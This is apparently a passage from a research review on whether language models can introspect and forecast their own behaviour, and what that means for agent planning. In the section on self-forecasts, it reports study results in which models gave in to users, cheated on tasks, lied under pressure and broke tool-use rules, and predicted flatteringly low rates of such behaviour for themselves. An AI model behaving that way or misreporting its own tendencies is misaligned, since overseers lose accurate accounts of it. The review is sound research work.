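In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results have simpler explanations. They added a condition to the insertion experiment in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct change to its internal activity. Four open models often reported an insertion here too, even when told to distinguish insertions from the prompt's influence. The models seemed to detect that something was odd rather than detect a direct change to their internal activity. The four did not include the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

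They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers derived new labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues require *second-order computation*, which means that the model must represent its own internal representations. They read the result in *Looking Inward* as meeting the first condition but not the second, because a model can simulate its own answer without representing how it produces answers. That objection matters for claims about self-awareness but has little bearing on planning. The coding agent needs a good estimate of q, and an estimate from self-simulation is as useful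 as one from introspection.

Predicting an internal state is also different from controlling it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could raise a score that a program computed from their internal activity while they repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. The models did not learn to raise the score reliably. An agent that foresees making an unwelcome choice may therefore be unable to change its disposition directly, and may have to change its situation instead, for instance by leaving itself a note.

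### The smallest change that would alter a decision

Self-prediction can also involve cases slightly different from one the model has just decided. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor may ask what would have to be different for the model to say "low risk". In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on such questions about income, house prices and heart disease.

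Each data set had between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, covering every combination of values for two to four features. The researchers recorded the model's decision on every case, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. An explanation was *valid* if the altered case changed the model's decision in a fresh conversation, and *minimal* if no smaller alteration would have done so.

When the models could make changes of any size, their explanations were usually valid but gave a doctor or house buyer very little information. To turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data set in 46% of cases. When the instructions asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and data sets, the models found the exact smallest change in an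 average of only 15% of cases.

Random variation in the decisions does not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one Llama model, and 91% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under every wording. The reasoning models could also compare the sizes of two changes almost perfectly, but they didn't predict their own decisions. In 30 written chains of reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often referred to the decision as if some other system had made it. Instructing the model to predict its own answer to each candidate raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

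In Pearl's terms, these are unusually easy counterfactuals. The researchers ran all the models except o3 with almost no randomness, so there was little hidden randomness to infer from the original answer, and a model only had to predict its answer to the altered case. The models still failed with as few as two features, and a planning agent has to predict its decisions in situations with many more.

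### What models say they would do

Developers want to know how an agent will behave over long tasks, which are expensive to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared 12 models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour in nine sets of tests, including tests of bias, giving in to users, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. The models predicted rates, such as how often they would drop a correct answer about a given school subject when a user objected. The table shows how well different forecasts tracked the differences between situations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

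| Forecast of a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's own, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
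| Average of the other models' forecasts about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average of the other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself never did better than asking it about AI agents in general. When given the exact questions, each model made forecasts that correlated almost as strongly with the other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

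In many of these tests, some behaviour was specific to each model, so the models had something to learn about themselves. Patterns shared across models explained nearly all of the differences in how well they answered questions on various subjects, but almost none of the differences in whether agents with tools broke the rules. Self-forecasts were also weak in the rule-breaking tests, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 in two of them, even when the model saw the opening of each task. These low correlations could reflect the difficulty of the task as well as a lack of self-knowledge, because the opening may contain too little information to predict a long interaction.

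Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on tests of ability. The coding agent would err in the same direction if it overestimated q and started rewrites it would not finish.

Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their forecasts but also changed their behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the models behaved before training. This seems to conflict with *Looking Inward*, where forecasts matched the changed behaviour. The results may differ because the models had to predict different things. A network can compute a short answer and identify its second letter in one pass, but it can't compute in one pass how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so training can only teach it to remember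 that rate.

A model's beliefs about the world may predict its actions better than its statements about itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. The most capable models came close to taking an action whenever the stated probability exceeded a fixed threshold. An observer who had learned this relation could explain roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in their decisions, even in a new subject area with a new framing. Weaker models were less consistent. The coding agent might therefore forecast its later choices better by predicting what it will believe at that point than by predicting its actions directly.

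That approach requires the agent to predict its later beliefs, which depend on what it discovers. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that agents' early uncertainty on long research tasks does not predict which attempts will fail. The agents often abandoned their line of search partway through, so their early state contained little information about how the attempt would end.

### Reading the plan or running the agent

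Agents trained by reinforcement learning offer a clearer comparison, because researchers can inspect their plans. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves in some ways as if it were planning, and IMPALA does not plan. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

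The network predicted MuZero's later actions correctly 40% of the time when given only the current position and move, and 87% of the time when also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had examined most often. This plan is strong evidence about those actions but does not guarantee them, because MuZero searches again before every move and may change its plan. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped much less.

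For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also ran the agent for five steps inside a learned world model and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was almost exact. They then made accurate modelling harder by using a smaller model, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position. Action forecasts generally lost more accuracy when they were based on simulation than when they were based on plans. An agent inside a poor simulation sees unfamiliar situations and may behave in ways it never would in the real game. A plan can still show what the agent will do even if the agent is wrong about where the plan will lead.

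The predictor also had to forecast whether the agent would step on a marked square within five moves. The square had no effect on the reward, and the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these forecasts, perhaps because the agents had learned to ignore the square. Neither plan reading nor simulation was consistently more robust to a poor world model here. Forecasting what an agent will do therefore isn't enough to forecast what will happen.

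Five moves is also a short horizon. If the 87% accuracy held independently for every block of five moves, the chance of correctly predicting 50 moves in a row would be 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. Planning can tolerate some of these errors, since two different routes may solve the same puzzle.

### From self-prediction to better plans

These results favour predicting an agent's behaviour by running it rather than by asking it what it would do. A planner with a good world model can try a first action, let the agent's policy choose the later ones inside the model, and score the result. This needs no privileged access, and it can produce behaviour for up to a complete task instead of a one-word answer. Asking takes less compute, but the evidence that it works is strongest for short answers and weakest for long sequences of choices, where it would save a planner the most compute. If the agent has to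 rely on asking itself, its forecasts about AI agents in general may be as accurate as its forecasts about itself, and less flattering.

None of these experiments measured whether better self-prediction leads to better plans. A suitable test would use a text game or coding task that researchers can reset, with the real program supplying every observation so that errors in a world model cannot affect the result. For each available first action a, the researchers would force the agent to take a and then let it continue as usual, many times over. The average score, V(a), is the true value of that action for this agent. The planner's loss is then

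max V(a) − V(â)

where â is the action it picks. Only the source of the forecast about later actions would vary:

- the agent's own prediction
- a prediction from a near-copy that has the same record of the agent's behaviour
- the assumption that the agent will play perfectly
- the agent's prediction for an unrelated situation, as a placebo
- a real continuation by the agent

If the agent's own prediction led to a smaller loss than the near-copy's, privileged access would have improved planning. If real continuations did no better than the placebo, self-prediction would not matter for that task, however accurate it was. Replacing a known share of the real continuations with wrong ones would show how much accuracy a planner needs. The researchers would have to measure V again once the agent used its forecasts at every step, because a coding agent that predicts it will give up on a rewrite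 may split the work into smaller pieces and finish it.
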